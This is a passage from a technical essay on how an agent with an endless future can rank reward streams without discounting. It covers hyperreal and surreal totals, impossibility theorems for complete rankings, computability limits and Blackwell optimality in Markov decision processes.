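A fixed ultrafilter fills these gaps but violates Stationarity. If ω is even, alternating at once is worth ω/2, waiting one step first is worth ω/2 + 0.4, and waiting two steps is worth ω/2 − 0.2. The robot therefore plans to wait exactly one step, as under fixed-step catching-up, but it never starts if it reapplies the rule at each step. If ω is odd, it starts immediately. Its behaviour thus depends on whether ω is even, which its designer settled arbitrarily by choosing the ultrafilter.

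A reader's comment on Schmied's *A personal update on infinite ethics*, a blog post welcoming Ord's paper, gives a more extreme case. It compares (1,−1,2,−2,...) with (−1,1,−2,2,...). If ω is even, both total zero. Putting a zero in front of each changes the totals to ω/2 and −ω/2, which differ by an infinite amount. If ω is odd, the original streams differ by an infinite amount, and adding the zeros makes their totals equal. Every free ultrafilter causes reversals of this kind, because a one-step delay turns odd positions into even ones.

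### What numbers add to an order

Differences between hyperreal totals show how much better one stream is than another. The first entry of (1,1,1,...) adds 1 to the total, while doubling every entry adds ω. An agent can also use ratios to tell that one endless future is half as good as another, and it can multiply totals by probabilities, which it could not do with only a ranking of streams.

The totals also give a constant reward equal in value to an uneven stream. Under catching-up, no constant reward is exactly as good as (1,0,1,0,...). Dividing this stream's hyperreal total by ω gives a constant reward of 1/2 if ω is even and 1/2 + 1/(2ω) if ω is odd. The second value exceeds 1/2 by an infinitesimal, so no real-valued reward equals it.

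### Objections to summing up to ω

Ord's method treats an infinite sum as having ω terms, but nothing in the construction makes ω special. A sum with ω² terms would also include every finite date, and it would give (1,1,1,...) the value ω². Ord suggests that someone may find a principled reason for using ω, or that another number system may supply one. Failing that, people could adopt ω by convention, as they once adopted a particular platinum bar as the metre.

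The comparison with the metre works for an agent that asserts only what holds on every ultrafilter, but it fails once the agent fixes one ultrafilter. Summing to ω + 1 instead of ω changes whether the number of terms is odd or even, which can change whether the robot waits, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two objects is longer.

Another problem, which Ord calls spillover and lists as unsolved, is that a sum with ω terms includes terms at infinite positions, such as those between ω/2 and ω, even though a stream has entries only at finite dates. Stopping the sum at a smaller infinite position doesn't help, because there is no smallest infinite hyperreal. All the finite dates come before position √ω, so together they contribute at most an infinitesimal share of the total of (1,1,1,...). Spillover doesn't affect comparisons that hold on every ultrafilter, since these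 depend only on partial sums at finite dates, but it makes it harder to interpret ω as the amount of reward an agent will collect.

The method also lacks closure, because it turns streams of real numbers into hyperreal totals but cannot directly add up a stream whose entries are hyperreal. This matters if infinitely many copies of an agent run at every step and each collects one unit, which produces the stream (ω,ω,ω,...). The natural total for this stream is ω², but (1,3,5,...) already has that total, because its partial sums are 1, 4, 9 and so on, even though it is worse at every date. Ord suggests counting a growing block of copies and dates together. The first n copies over the first n dates collect n² units, which gives ω² again. On this count, the two futures are equally good, so the agent would have to give up Strong Pareto for streams with infinite entries.

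Finally, a critic could argue that hyperreal totals are only "asymptotics in disguise", because anyone can compare the growth of partial sums directly and describe one total as growing like T and another like √T. Ord largely agrees, and does not claim that hyperreals are necessary. But mathematicians could also replace π with statements about sequences of fractions. Treating π as a number lets them use it in equations without writing out a limit each time, and Ord expects the same benefit from ω.

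This reply is convincing for streams such as (2,2,2,...), whose total has a simple formula. The analogy with π is weaker for streams without such a formula, because a sequence of fractions that approaches π determines it completely, while the partial sums of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... determine a hyperreal only together with a choice that nobody can specify.

### Surreal numbers

John Conway's surreal numbers do not require an ultrafilter. Conway built them in stages, defining each new number as the simplest one between two sets of earlier numbers. When both sets are empty, that number is 0. The simplest number above 0 is 1, and the simplest number above all of 0, 1, 2, 3, ... is ω. The next stage includes ω − 1, the simplest number above every whole number but below ω.

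In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2021) prove a version of the expected utility theorem with surreal values and apply it to Pascal's wager. In their theory, a certainty of ω is better than a 50% chance of it, a distinction the extended reals cannot express. But the theory covers only decisions with finitely many possible states of the world, and they leave infinite sums to future work.

Adding up an endless stream requires an infinite sum, which is difficult to define here. The partial sums of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are all below ω, but they are also all below ω − 1, ω/2 and √ω, and there is no least number above them. An agent could choose ω as the simplest candidate, but it would still need a general rule for streams such as (1,0,1,0,...).

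### Rewards that real numbers cannot represent

So far each reward has been a real number, and only the totals have been infinite. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends paying attention to the limits of such rewards and being open to other ways of describing goals. Alexander argues in *The Archimedean trap* (2020) that some tasks need rewards outside the real numbers.

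The argument relies on the Archimedean property, which the real numbers have and the hyperreals lack. If each number in an endless sequence of reals exceeds the one before it by at least some fixed positive amount, the sequence eventually passes every real number. Suppose a task has outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, ..., each significantly better than the last, and another outcome y that is significantly better than all of them. If "significantly better" always means a reward at least r higher, for some fixed positive r, then the rewards for x₀, x₁, x₂, ... must eventually exceed the reward for y, so no real-valued reward can represent the task accurately.

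Alexander's examples include a surgical robot that can make a series of mistakes, each worse than the last but all significantly better than killing the patient. A more formal example is an agent that earns applause for writing strong mathematical theories. It can start with ordinary arithmetic and repeatedly add the statement that the theory so far is consistent. Each new theory is significantly stronger than the one before, and a further theory that proves they are all consistent together is significantly stronger than any of them.

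Alexander argues that a very large finite reward can't stand in for an infinite one, using a choice between two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives ω on every press whose number is a power of two (the first, second, fourth, eighth and so on) and nothing on other presses. If a designer replaces ω with a million, then after press 1,048,576 of the blue button, the next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away, so the agent would do better by pressing red.

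Choosing a larger finite number only postpones the switch. If a finite reward R replaces ω, pressing blue forever is worth about R times log₂ ω, which is a smaller infinity than the ω earned by pressing red forever. The designer could make the payments grow with the gaps between them, but Alexander objects that this hard-codes the right answer and works only because the environment is simple enough to understand in advance.

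The argument is valid, but it threatens real-valued rewards less than Alexander suggests. The problem does not arise if a designer denies that any outcome is infinitely more important than another. Real numbers can also preserve the order of the outcomes if the gaps between rewards are allowed to shrink. For example, the surgical robot's increasingly bad mistakes could earn rewards of 0, −1/2, −3/4, −7/8, ..., which all stay above a reward of −2 for killing the patient. The drawback is that the later mistakes earn almost the same reward, so small measurement errors would eventually hide the differences between them.

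Alexander goes further and concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent agent should at least be able to understand and attempt such tasks. But an agent can reason about infinite quantities and attempt tasks involving them without receiving infinite rewards in training. The argument shows a limit on what a reward signal can represent, not on what an agent can learn to do.

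Alexander proposes two ways to change reinforcement learning: replace numerical rewards with preferences between actions or sequences of actions, or take rewards from a larger number system. Alexander considers hyperreals useful for proving theorems about agents but of little practical use as rewards, because nobody can exhibit an ultrafilter. Alexander finds surreals more promising, though a program would need elaborate symbolic machinery to work with them. No single program can represent every computable level of the surreals, so each agent could handle only environments whose rewards stay below some level.

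### Storing infinite values in a machine

The simplest system that Alexander considers is the formal Laurent series, which is a list of coefficients for powers of ω. The list has a highest power but may contain endlessly many lower ones. To compare two lists, an agent starts at the highest power and looks for the first coefficient that differs. A machine can store a finite list such as (3, −2, 7), meaning 3ω² − 2ω + 7, and add two lists entry by entry. *Numerical computations and mathematical modelling with infinite and infinitesimal numbers* — 

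a paper from 2012 — cites a 2004 patent application by Sergeyev for a computer system that stores infinite and infinitesimal quantities and calculates with them.

Short lists are enough for streams that eventually repeat. After T steps, the partial sum is the long-run average times T, plus a constant that depends only on where T falls in the repeating cycle. With a cycle of two steps, the agent needs one coefficient for ω and two constants, one for odd ω and one for even ω.

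| Stream | Coefficient of ω | Constant if ω is odd | Constant if ω is even | Average constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,...) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1,...) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1,0,1,0,...) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,1,0,1,...) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 |
| (0.4,1,0,1,0,...) | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| (0.4,0.4,0.4,...) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can apply the overtaking criterion to the streams in the table by first comparing their coefficients of ω. If these are equal, it checks whether one stream has the higher constant in both cases. Comparing the average constants at the second step instead gives the limit-discounted ranking. For example, (1,0,1,0,...) leads (0,1,0,1,...) by 0.5 and (0.4,1,0,1,0,...) by 0.1, the same leads as in the previous section. Every stationary policy in a finite Markov decision process produces a repeating stream plus a remainder with a finite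 sum, so lists of this kind cover all such policies, apart from infinitesimal differences.

Rewards can also be lists of numbers. The standard argument for a single utility number assumes that if q ranks between p and r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that without this assumption, utilities become lists, which the agent compares from the first entry to the last. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over time. If past events do not affect preferences about the future, the value of a sequence of events is the first event's reward list plus a transformed version of the value of the rest. In this transformation, lower-priority entries never affect higher-priority ones.

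The main application Shakerinava and colleagues give is safety. If one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration, the agent needs only two entries, the probability of staying safe followed by the expected reward. In one of their examples, an agent gives up the higher reward when the path to it is riskier, but takes it when both paths are equally safe. The same approach handles Alexander's buttons. If each ω payment counts as (1,0) and each red press as (0,1), pressing blue is ahead from the first press. But their theorems concern finite sequences of events, so an agent with an endless future would still need a rule such as catching-up to compare the running totals.

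Finite lists of whole-number powers of ω cannot represent some of the streams in this section. The total of (1,2,4,...) is greater than every power of ω, so no list is large enough for it. Alexander proves a related limit for Laurent series, showing that a sequence that keeps rising from one order of infinity to the next, such as ω, ω², ω³, ..., eventually exceeds every number in the system. The lists also leave out √ω, which is greater than every constant but less than every positive multiple of ω. Ord notes that lists of this kind cannot represent the dense range of lesser infinities. A programmer could allow fractional powers, then logarithms and exponentials, but each addition makes comparisons more complicated, and any fixed set of formulas leaves out some streams.

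Estimation error creates a further problem for an agent that learns the coefficients from experience. Suppose two policies both average exactly 0.5 cans per step, and one also brings a one-off bonus of a thousand cans. If the agent estimates the average as 0.5000 for the policy with the bonus and 0.5001 for the other, it will give up the thousand cans. More data shrinks the error, but any error left in the first coefficient that favors the wrong policy still outweighs the bonus.

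Treating close estimates as ties creates a different problem, because the agent's preferences can become circular. Suppose the agent ignores differences of up to 0.015 in the coefficient of ω, and three policies have totals of 0.50ω + 10, 0.51ω + 5 and 0.52ω. The agent prefers the first to the second and the second to the third, because the coefficients in each pair differ by only 0.01, so it compares the constants. But it prefers the third to the first, because their coefficients differ by 0.02. As a result, it could keep switching between the three policies.

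## Why no usable rule ranks every pair of streams

Every explicit rule proposed so far that satisfies both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Hyperreal sums with a fixed ultrafilter rank every pair, but nobody can specify the ultrafilter. Economists have proved that no explicit rule can satisfy both axioms and rank every pair. A separate, simpler argument shows that no program can apply even an explicit rule to every pair.

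### Continuity and real-valued scores

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, studied which conditions on a ranking imply impatience. Diamond reports a theorem, credited to Menahem Yaari, that no complete ranking of streams with utilities between 0 and 1 can satisfy Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity and continuity together. As in Koopmans's argument for discounting, continuity means that small enough changes in utilities never overturn a strict preference.

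One stream is enough to show the conflict:

x = (0, 1, 1/2, 1, 2/3, 1/3, 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4, ...)

After the opening zero, x consists of blocks that each descend from 1, the first in steps of a half, the next in steps of a third, then a quarter, and so on. One block descends in hundredths, from 1 to 0.01. We move its 1 to the first date, shift its other values one place earlier, and put the opening zero in the block's last place. This rearranges finitely many entries, so by Finite Anonymity the new stream is exactly as good as x. It has one unit more than x at the first date and a hundredth less at each of 100 other dates.

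Using later blocks makes these losses as small as we like, so the rearranged streams get arbitrarily close to a stream z that has a 1 at the first date and otherwise matches x. Strong Pareto ranks z above x, and by continuity any stream close enough to z must also be better than x. But the rearranged streams are all exactly as good as x.

Unlike Koopmans's argument, this one doesn't need Additivity. Continuity is still the easiest assumption to give up. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, calls it a rather technical condition and notes that what it requires depends on how one measures the distance between streams. Under one extreme measure, every ranking is continuous.

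In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped the continuity requirement and asked only for a score, a function that assigns higher real numbers to better streams. They proved that no score can satisfy both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, even if every utility in a stream is either 0 or 1.

The fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let u(r) be the stream with a 1 at date n if the n-th fraction on the list is below r, and a 0 otherwise. Let v(r) be the same stream with its first 0 changed to a 1. By Strong Pareto, v(r) scores higher than u(r), so the two scores mark off an interval on the number line.

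For any number s larger than r, the stream u(s) has a 1 wherever u(r) does, and also at infinitely many other dates. If the extra 1 in v(r) is not already at one of those dates, a single swap moves it there, so u(s) must score higher than v(r). The intervals for different numbers therefore never overlap, so each contains a different fraction. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so no such score exists.

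Discounted sums and long-run averages are both real numbers, so each must violate one of the two conditions. The theorem doesn't apply to hyperreal totals, because they aren't real numbers.

A weaker Pareto condition sometimes makes a score possible. Dubey and Laguzzi require a strict preference only when one stream is never worse and is better at all but finitely many dates. They prove that an anonymous score meeting this condition exists exactly when the set of possible utilities has no subset ordered like the integers, which have no lowest or highest member. Any finite set of utilities qualifies, and so do the whole numbers from 0 upwards. The interval from 0 to 1 doesn't, because it contains ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ....

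For whole-number utilities, the score depends first on how often the lowest level occurs, with fewer occurrences being better. If two streams tie, the comparison moves to the next level, and it stops at the first level that occurs infinitely often. This score would be a poor guide for a reward-collecting agent. It ranks (2,2,2,...) above (1,2,4,...) because the second stream contains a single 1, and it ranks (1,0,1,0,...) no higher than endless zeros. On the same principle, the can-collecting robot would always wait, even if waiting brought in only a thousandth of a can per step.

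### A complete ranking that nobody can describe

*Equity Among Generations* (Svensson, 1980) proves that there is a complete ranking that meets Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity. *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame, 2007) sketches the proof and notes that the same conditions describe both a perfectly patient agent and a society that treats generations equally.

The proof starts from a rule that ranks y above x only if some finite rearrangement of y is nowhere worse than x and somewhere better. This leaves most pairs unranked. To fill one gap, we can declare either stream better and add whatever follows by transitivity. But there are uncountably many gaps, so we can't list them and fill them one by one. Svensson instead used Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 lemma, which guarantees that some consistent way of filling all the gaps exists. The lemma relies on the Axiom of Choice,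 which says that for any collection of non-empty sets, one can pick a member from each, even when no rule specifies which member to pick.

Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Michel conjectured in 2003 that every such proof must rely on the Axiom of Choice or something like it. Zame and Lauwers confirmed this independently.

In a coin-toss version of Zame's argument, fair coins determine whether each entry of two streams, x and y, is 0 or 1. Under Finite Anonymity, rearranging finitely many entries of either stream never affects whether x beats y. The Hewitt–Savage zero-one law then implies that the chance that x beats y is either 0 or 1. By symmetry, y has the same chance of beating x. These chances can't both be 1, so both are 0. If the ranking is complete, x and y therefore tie with probability 1.

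It follows that almost every random stream x ties with the same fixed stream y. Flipping the first entry of x gives a stream that is just as random, so it almost always ties with y too, and therefore with x. But Strong Pareto ranks one of these two streams above the other, because they differ only at the first date.

The contradiction is avoided because the event "x beats y" has no probability. Mathematicians call such a set of outcomes non-measurable. In 1970 Robert Solovay showed that the usual axioms of set theory, with only a weak form of the Axiom of Choice, cannot prove that non-measurable sets exist. According to Zame, that weak form is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis. Zame also uses another of Solovay's results to show that, even with the full Axiom of Choice, nobody can write down a definition and prove that it gives a complete ranking with the two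 properties.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, requires a strict preference only when infinitely many dates improve. For any infinite set of dates, the proof constructs a stream in which a reward of 1 switches on at the first date, off at the second, on at the third and so on. It compares this stream with its reverse, which swaps the on and off periods, and puts the set of dates into a collection if the reverse is better. Lauwers shows that, for any infinite set of dates, removing some of them can change whether the set belongs to the collection. If the reverse is better, for instance, removing the first date makes the two streams trade places, except in a finite opening stretch. A collection with this property is called non-Ramsey, and its existence also depends on the Axiom of Choice.

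Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) prove in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* that the existence of complete rankings satisfying Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity requires strictly more of the Axiom of Choice than the existence of non-measurable or non-Ramsey sets. Weakening the Pareto condition helps only when the utility scale is simple. If the condition requires a strict preference only when utility rises at every date, ranking streams by their lowest entry works for whole numbers from 0 upwards. If utilities can also be negative integers, *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) lists the existence of a non-Ramsey set among the consequences of having such a complete ranking.

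Zame's coin-toss argument also applies to explicit rules that are incomplete. For almost every pair of random streams x and y, the cumulative lead of x over y changes sign forever, so catching-up leaves the pair unranked. This is less of a problem for an agent choosing between two policies, because it compares their expected streams before any coin is tossed, and here both expected streams are (0.5,0.5,0.5,...).

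### What this means for a programmer

If someone wrote a function that compared any two streams, always answered "better", "worse" or "equal", and satisfied both conditions, its code would explicitly describe a complete ranking. Zame's theorem implies that nobody could prove that the code worked. Svensson's proof that such a ranking exists gives no method for comparing two streams. Lauwers borrows an image from the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared such proofs to news that a treasure exists, without its location.

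Storing part of an ultrafilter doesn't solve the problem either. A programmer could declare that the even dates form a large set and let the program work out the consequences. But the program is still an explicit rule, no matter how many such declarations it contains, so it leaves some pairs of streams unranked.

The theorems cover all streams, including those that no program could generate, so they leave open whether the computable streams alone can be ranked without the Axiom of Choice. They can. There are countably many programs, so we can list the streams they generate and go through the pairs one by one. Whenever a pair is still unranked, we could rank the stream whose program comes first in the list higher. This describes a complete ranking of all computable streams without the Axiom of Choice. But the agent's preferences would depend on quirks of the programming language, and no program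 could carry out the procedure, for a reason unrelated to the Axiom of Choice.

### What a program can find out from part of a stream

Any procedure that ranks every pair of streams by reading their entries, and always halts, must violate Strong Pareto. Suppose both streams are all zeros. The procedure halts after reading finitely many entries, so there is a date N after which it has read nothing. If it ranks the first stream higher or the two as equal, we can change entry N + 1 of the second stream from 0 to 1. The procedure reads the same entries as before and returns the same ranking, but Strong Pareto now ranks the second stream higher. If it instead ranks the second stream higher when both are all zeros, making the same change to the first stream produces a violation.

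The proof uses neither Finite Anonymity nor completeness. Allowing the answer "unranked" doesn't help, because raising one entry makes that answer wrong too. So if a ranking satisfies Strong Pareto, no procedure can apply it correctly to every pair of streams, even if its definition is simple, as it is for catching-up.

A procedure that can inspect the code behind each stream also cannot rank every pair. For any program P, we can define a stream that has a 1 at step t if P halts at exactly step t, and a 0 otherwise. This stream is better than endless zeros if P ever halts, and equal to them if it doesn't. A procedure that could always compare the two would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

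A commenter on *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* made a stronger claim, that no algorithm can compare computable streams even if it only has to prefer a stream that is better at every date. The suggested proof used a stream computed by running the algorithm and then doing the opposite of what it predicts. But if the algorithm never returns an answer, the computation never produces a first entry, so it doesn't define a stream. The claim is also false for integer-valued streams, because an algorithm can compare their first entries. The impossibility needs a condition like Strong Pareto, under which improving a stream at any one date, with the others unchanged, makes it better.

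Discounted sums satisfy Strong Pareto, so no program can detect every exact tie between them. But an agent can approximate the comparison as closely as it likes. Suppose γ = 0.99 and every reward lies between 0 and 1. After the first 917 entries, the rest of a stream adds at most 0.01 to its discounted sum, so an agent that picks whichever stream is then ahead loses at most 0.01 units of discounted reward. An agent that instead keeps reading until the lead exceeds anything the remaining entries could make up will eventually stop with a correct answer, unless the totals are equal, in which case it will read forever.

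Rules that treat all dates alike have no such guarantee. A stream that begins with a million ones can still have any long-run average from 0 to 1, so reading those entries doesn't narrow the range. Under catching-up, a stream that leads by a million units after a million steps may still be worse. Hyperreal totals have the same problem, because any infinite part of a total comes from entries the agent hasn't read.

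To use these rules, the agent must know something about how the streams continue. If it knows that a stream repeats every p steps from date k onwards, the first k + p entries determine the whole stream. The agent has this kind of knowledge in finite decision problems with known probabilities, where the limit-discounted criterion ranks every pair of stationary policies.

### Choosing between unranked options

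An agent with an incomplete ranking can still rule out many options. Call an option *best* if it is at least as good as every other available option, and *undominated* if no other option is better. Every undominated option is best when the ranking is complete, but an incomplete ranking can leave several options undominated and none of them best. Asheim and colleagues note that an incomplete ranking can still be effective if it rules out all but a few options.

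Suppose the robot can wait any number of steps before it starts alternating, collecting 0.4 cans each step it waits. Catching-up ranks waiting two or more steps below waiting two fewer, and it ranks waiting forever below starting at once. That leaves two undominated plans, starting at once and waiting one step. Neither is best, because catching-up ranks neither above the other, but the robot can safely pick either.

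If the robot chooses one step at a time, it may wait twice, as in the earlier example, and end up permanently 0.2 cans worse off than if it had started at once.

The robot can prevent this by keeping a record of the plans it has turned down and refusing any action that would leave it worse off than one of them. After its first wait, it compares complete streams from the original starting date, including the 0.4 cans it has already collected. Waiting again would give it (0.4,0.4,1,0,1,0,...), which is worse than the stream it passed up, so it starts. The drawback is that two robots in the same state can act differently because their histories differ.

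Alternatively, the robot can commit to a plan. At the start it lists its complete plans, strikes out the dominated ones, picks one of those that remain and follows it. Commitment often requires an agent, such as a hyperbolic discounter, to do things it no longer wants to do. Under catching-up this never happens if the environment is predictable. If another continuation were better than the rest of the plan at some later step, then by Stationarity it would still be better with the rewards already received placed in front of both. The original plan would therefore have been dominated from the start, and the robot would have struck it out.

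This argument fails for rules that violate Stationarity, such as fixed-step catching-up. It also assumes that the robot knows its future options in advance. When an unexpected option turns up, the robot has to make a new plan, but it should still compare whole streams from the original date.

### Does incompleteness make an agent exploitable?

Someone who wants the robot's time could exploit its indecision by giving it 0.4 cans for each step it waits, although waiting loses it half a can per step on average.

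Decision theorists disagree about what such cases prove. Critics of incomplete preferences take the cases as evidence of irrationality, since an agent can make a series of choices that its preferences permit and end up with an outcome that is worse, by those same preferences, than one it could have had. An agent with complete, transitive preferences doesn't need to keep records to avoid this. Critics add that the remedies implicitly make the agent's preferences complete, because a robot that has waited once and refuses to wait again acts as if it had ranked the two plans all along.

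Defenders reply that the robot's preferences permit the loss but don't require it. An agent with circular preferences strictly prefers each step around the circle, so its preferences lead it to the loss. The robot never prefers waiting, and it can avoid the loss without ever choosing an option it considers worse. Defenders therefore blame the exploitation on a careless method of choosing, which the designer can replace without changing the ranking.

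The defenders are also right that such an agent need not behave as if its ranking were complete. Suppose one robot plans to start at once and another plans to wait once. Each is offered a bonus of 0.1 cans at the first step to switch to the other's plan. Catching-up doesn't rank either robot's plan against its offer, so both robots may refuse. No complete, transitive ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto allows both refusals, because the first refusal would imply that starting at once is better than waiting once when neither carries a bonus, and the second would imply that it is worse.

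But the same two refusals give the critics a better argument. If both robots switched, together they would collect 0.2 more cans at the first date and the same number at every later date. An owner who lets each robot decide separately is therefore certain to lose 0.2 cans, even though neither robot has made a mistake by its own ranking. A record of one robot's past options would not reveal the problem. To avoid the loss, the owner has to add the two streams and compare plans for both robots together.

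## Whether a best policy exists and can be followed

An agent acts by following a policy, so a ranking of streams is useful to it only if some available policy produces a stream that no other policy beats, and the agent does not come to prefer another policy after it has started. In models with finitely many states and actions, the limit-discounted criterion meets both requirements, but catching-up often fails the first. In larger models, if the agent does not discount, there may be a better policy for every policy it could choose.

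### A choice with no overtaking-optimal policy

Jonsson calls a policy optimal under a ranking if, from every starting state, its expected stream is at least as good as every other policy's. The following model has three states.

- In s₁, action a₁ earns 2 and leads to s₂, while action a₂ earns c and leads to s₃.
- In s₂, every action earns 0 and leads to s₃.
- In s₃, every action earns 2 and leads to s₂.

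Only the first choice matters. Action a₁ produces u = (2,0,2,0,...), and action a₂ produces (c,2,0,2,...), which is u delayed by one step, with c as the first reward to compensate for the delay. This is the can-collecting robot's choice between alternating at once and waiting first, with the rewards doubled.

As before, the cumulative lead of u alternates, here between 2 − c and −c, so no overtaking-optimal policy exists if c lies strictly between 0 and 2. (Jonsson uses "overtaking" for Gale's criterion, but catching-up and strict overtaking have the same problem here.)

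Average reward has the opposite fault of ignoring one-off rewards, so both actions are optimal whatever c is. Under average overtaking, a₁ has an average lead of 1 − c, so a₁ is optimal exactly when c is at most 1, and a₂ exactly when c is at least 1.

One response is to accept any undominated policy, as economists who study long-run growth have often done. In the example, both actions then qualify for every c between 0 and 2.

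Even this lower standard can be impossible to meet. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, study an agent that wants to reach a target state. One strategy overtakes another if, from some date on, it has a higher probability of having reached the target. They construct a finite problem in which every strategy is overtaken by another.

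Two facts limit the significance of this result. First, some stationary strategy maximizes the probability of ever reaching the target. Between two strategies that attain this maximum, any lead shrinks to zero, so they are equally good under Gale's criterion and the limit-discounted criterion. Second, the construction needs special transition probabilities. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that if the probabilities are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, some stationary strategy overtakes every other stationary strategy.

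### Why any optimum is an average-overtaking optimum

Jonsson's main theorem applies to any ranking, complete or not, that satisfies Strong Pareto, Finite Anonymity, Additivity, Stationarity and Continuity. Catching-up also meets these five conditions. If a policy is optimal among stationary policies under such a ranking, it is also average-overtaking optimal among them.

The three-state example contains most of the reasoning. Suppose c is 1.2 and some ranking of this kind makes a₁ optimal, so that u is at least as good as (1.2,u). As in the earlier argument about compensation for a delay, Stationarity and transitivity imply that u is at least as good as (1.2,1.2,u). But these two streams differ only over the first two steps, where u earns 2 and the other earns 2.4, so u must rank lower, which is a contradiction. The same argument shows that a₁ cannot be optimal for any c above 1, and reversing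 the comparisons shows that a₂ cannot be optimal for any c below 1.

For the general case, consider two stationary policies with the same average reward. Let s be the stream whose entry at each step is the first policy's total reward so far minus the second's. As in the proof for the limit-discounted criterion, the first policy's stream is at least as good as the second's if and only if s is at least as good as (0,s). If so, then by repeated use of Stationarity, s is at least as good as s delayed by any number of steps n.

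At any late date, the total of s minus the total of its delayed version is the sum of the last n leads. The leads settle into a repeating pattern, so if they average less than zero, this sum stays below some negative number for a large enough n, and the delayed version stays ahead. Continuity and Strong Pareto then rank the delayed version strictly higher, which is a contradiction. The leads of an optimal policy therefore cannot average less than zero, which is the test for average overtaking. If two policies have different average rewards, the five conditions already rank the one with the higher average above the other.

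The converse of the theorem is false. At c = 0.5, a₁ is average-overtaking optimal, but Gale's criterion, which satisfies all five conditions, cannot rank the two actions. If a designer accepts the conditions, any optimum under their ranking is therefore also average-overtaking optimal, but the ranking may have no optimum.

Every finite Markov decision process has a stationary policy that is optimal under average overtaking. Because this policy is optimal from every state, it remains optimal when the agent reapplies the criterion after each step. This result does not cover policies whose actions depend on the time step, which can generate irregular streams that even average overtaking cannot rank.

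### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some γ₀ below one such that the policy is optimal under geometric discounting for every discount factor γ between γ₀ and one. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite Markov decision process has a stationary policy with this property.

The proof uses the fact that there are only finitely many stationary policies that do not randomize. From a given state, the discounted value of each policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such values can cross only finitely often unless they are equal for every γ. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors from zero to one therefore split into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal stationary policy. The policy for the interval that ends at one is Blackwell optimal.

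In Jonsson's example, the discounted lead of a₁ over a₂ is

2/(1 + γ) − c.

With c = 1.1, the lead is negative for every γ above 0.818, so a₂ is Blackwell optimal, but an agent with γ = 0.8 would choose a₁. With c = 1.001, a₂ is better only when γ exceeds 0.998.

At c = 1, the lead is (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). It tends to zero as γ approaches one, so the limit-discounted criterion ranks the two actions equally. But the lead is positive for every γ below one, so only a₁ is Blackwell-optimal. Blackwell optimality is thus a stricter version of the limit-discounted criterion. It breaks ties in favour of earlier rewards, so it violates Finite Anonymity, but only between options that the limit-discounted criterion ranks equally.

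This tie-breaker can prevent endless delay. Under the limit-discounted criterion, a robot that earns 0.5 cans per step by waiting could postpone alternating forever, because each delay is harmless on its own. A Blackwell-optimal robot starts alternating immediately, because for every γ below one, starting now is worth slightly more than starting a step later.

*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same property to shorten the reasoning of language models. Among the policies with the highest chance of a correct answer, Blackwell optimality selects the one with the shortest responses. A fixed γ may instead favor a less accurate policy with shorter responses. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time after 1,000 steps of reasoning and another is right 80% of the time after 100 steps. With γ = 0.999, their discounted values are 0.33 and 0.72,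 so the agent picks the less accurate policy. It would pick the more accurate one only if γ were above about 0.99987.

### How close to one γ must be

An agent can compute a Blackwell-optimal policy without choosing γ. For each state, the agent computes a list of numbers that describes how a policy's discounted value behaves as γ tends to one. The first number is the average reward, and the second is the constant that the limit-discounted criterion uses to break ties in the average. Later numbers reflect finer differences in timing. The agent starts with any policy and changes its action in a state whenever the change improves the first number that differs. This process, called policy iteration, ends after finitely many rounds because each round improves the policy. In a model with n states, the first n numbers on each list are enough.

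The other way is to solve an ordinary discounted problem with γ above the last point at which the optimal policy changes, known as the Blackwell threshold. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, calculate how high that threshold can be. They assume that rewards are whole numbers between −W and W and that every transition probability is a multiple of 1/M. Writing γ as 1/(1 + ρ), they prove that any policy that is optimal for γ is Blackwell optimal if

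1/ρ > 4 × W × M^(n−1) × B,

where B is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 objects (6 for three states and 462 for ten).

In Jonsson's example with c = 1.02, multiplying the rewards by 50 turns them into the whole numbers 0, 51 and 100. There are three states and no randomness, so M is 1 and the bound is 4 × 100 × 6 = 2,400. Any γ above about 0.9996 is therefore safe. The true threshold is 0.961, so the guarantee is stricter than necessary but still usable.

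With random transitions, the bound grows very quickly. For ten states, rewards up to 10 and probabilities in hundredths, it requires γ to be within about 5 × 10⁻²³ of one. A formula from an earlier paper, *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games*, would require γ to be within about 10⁻⁴⁹ of one.

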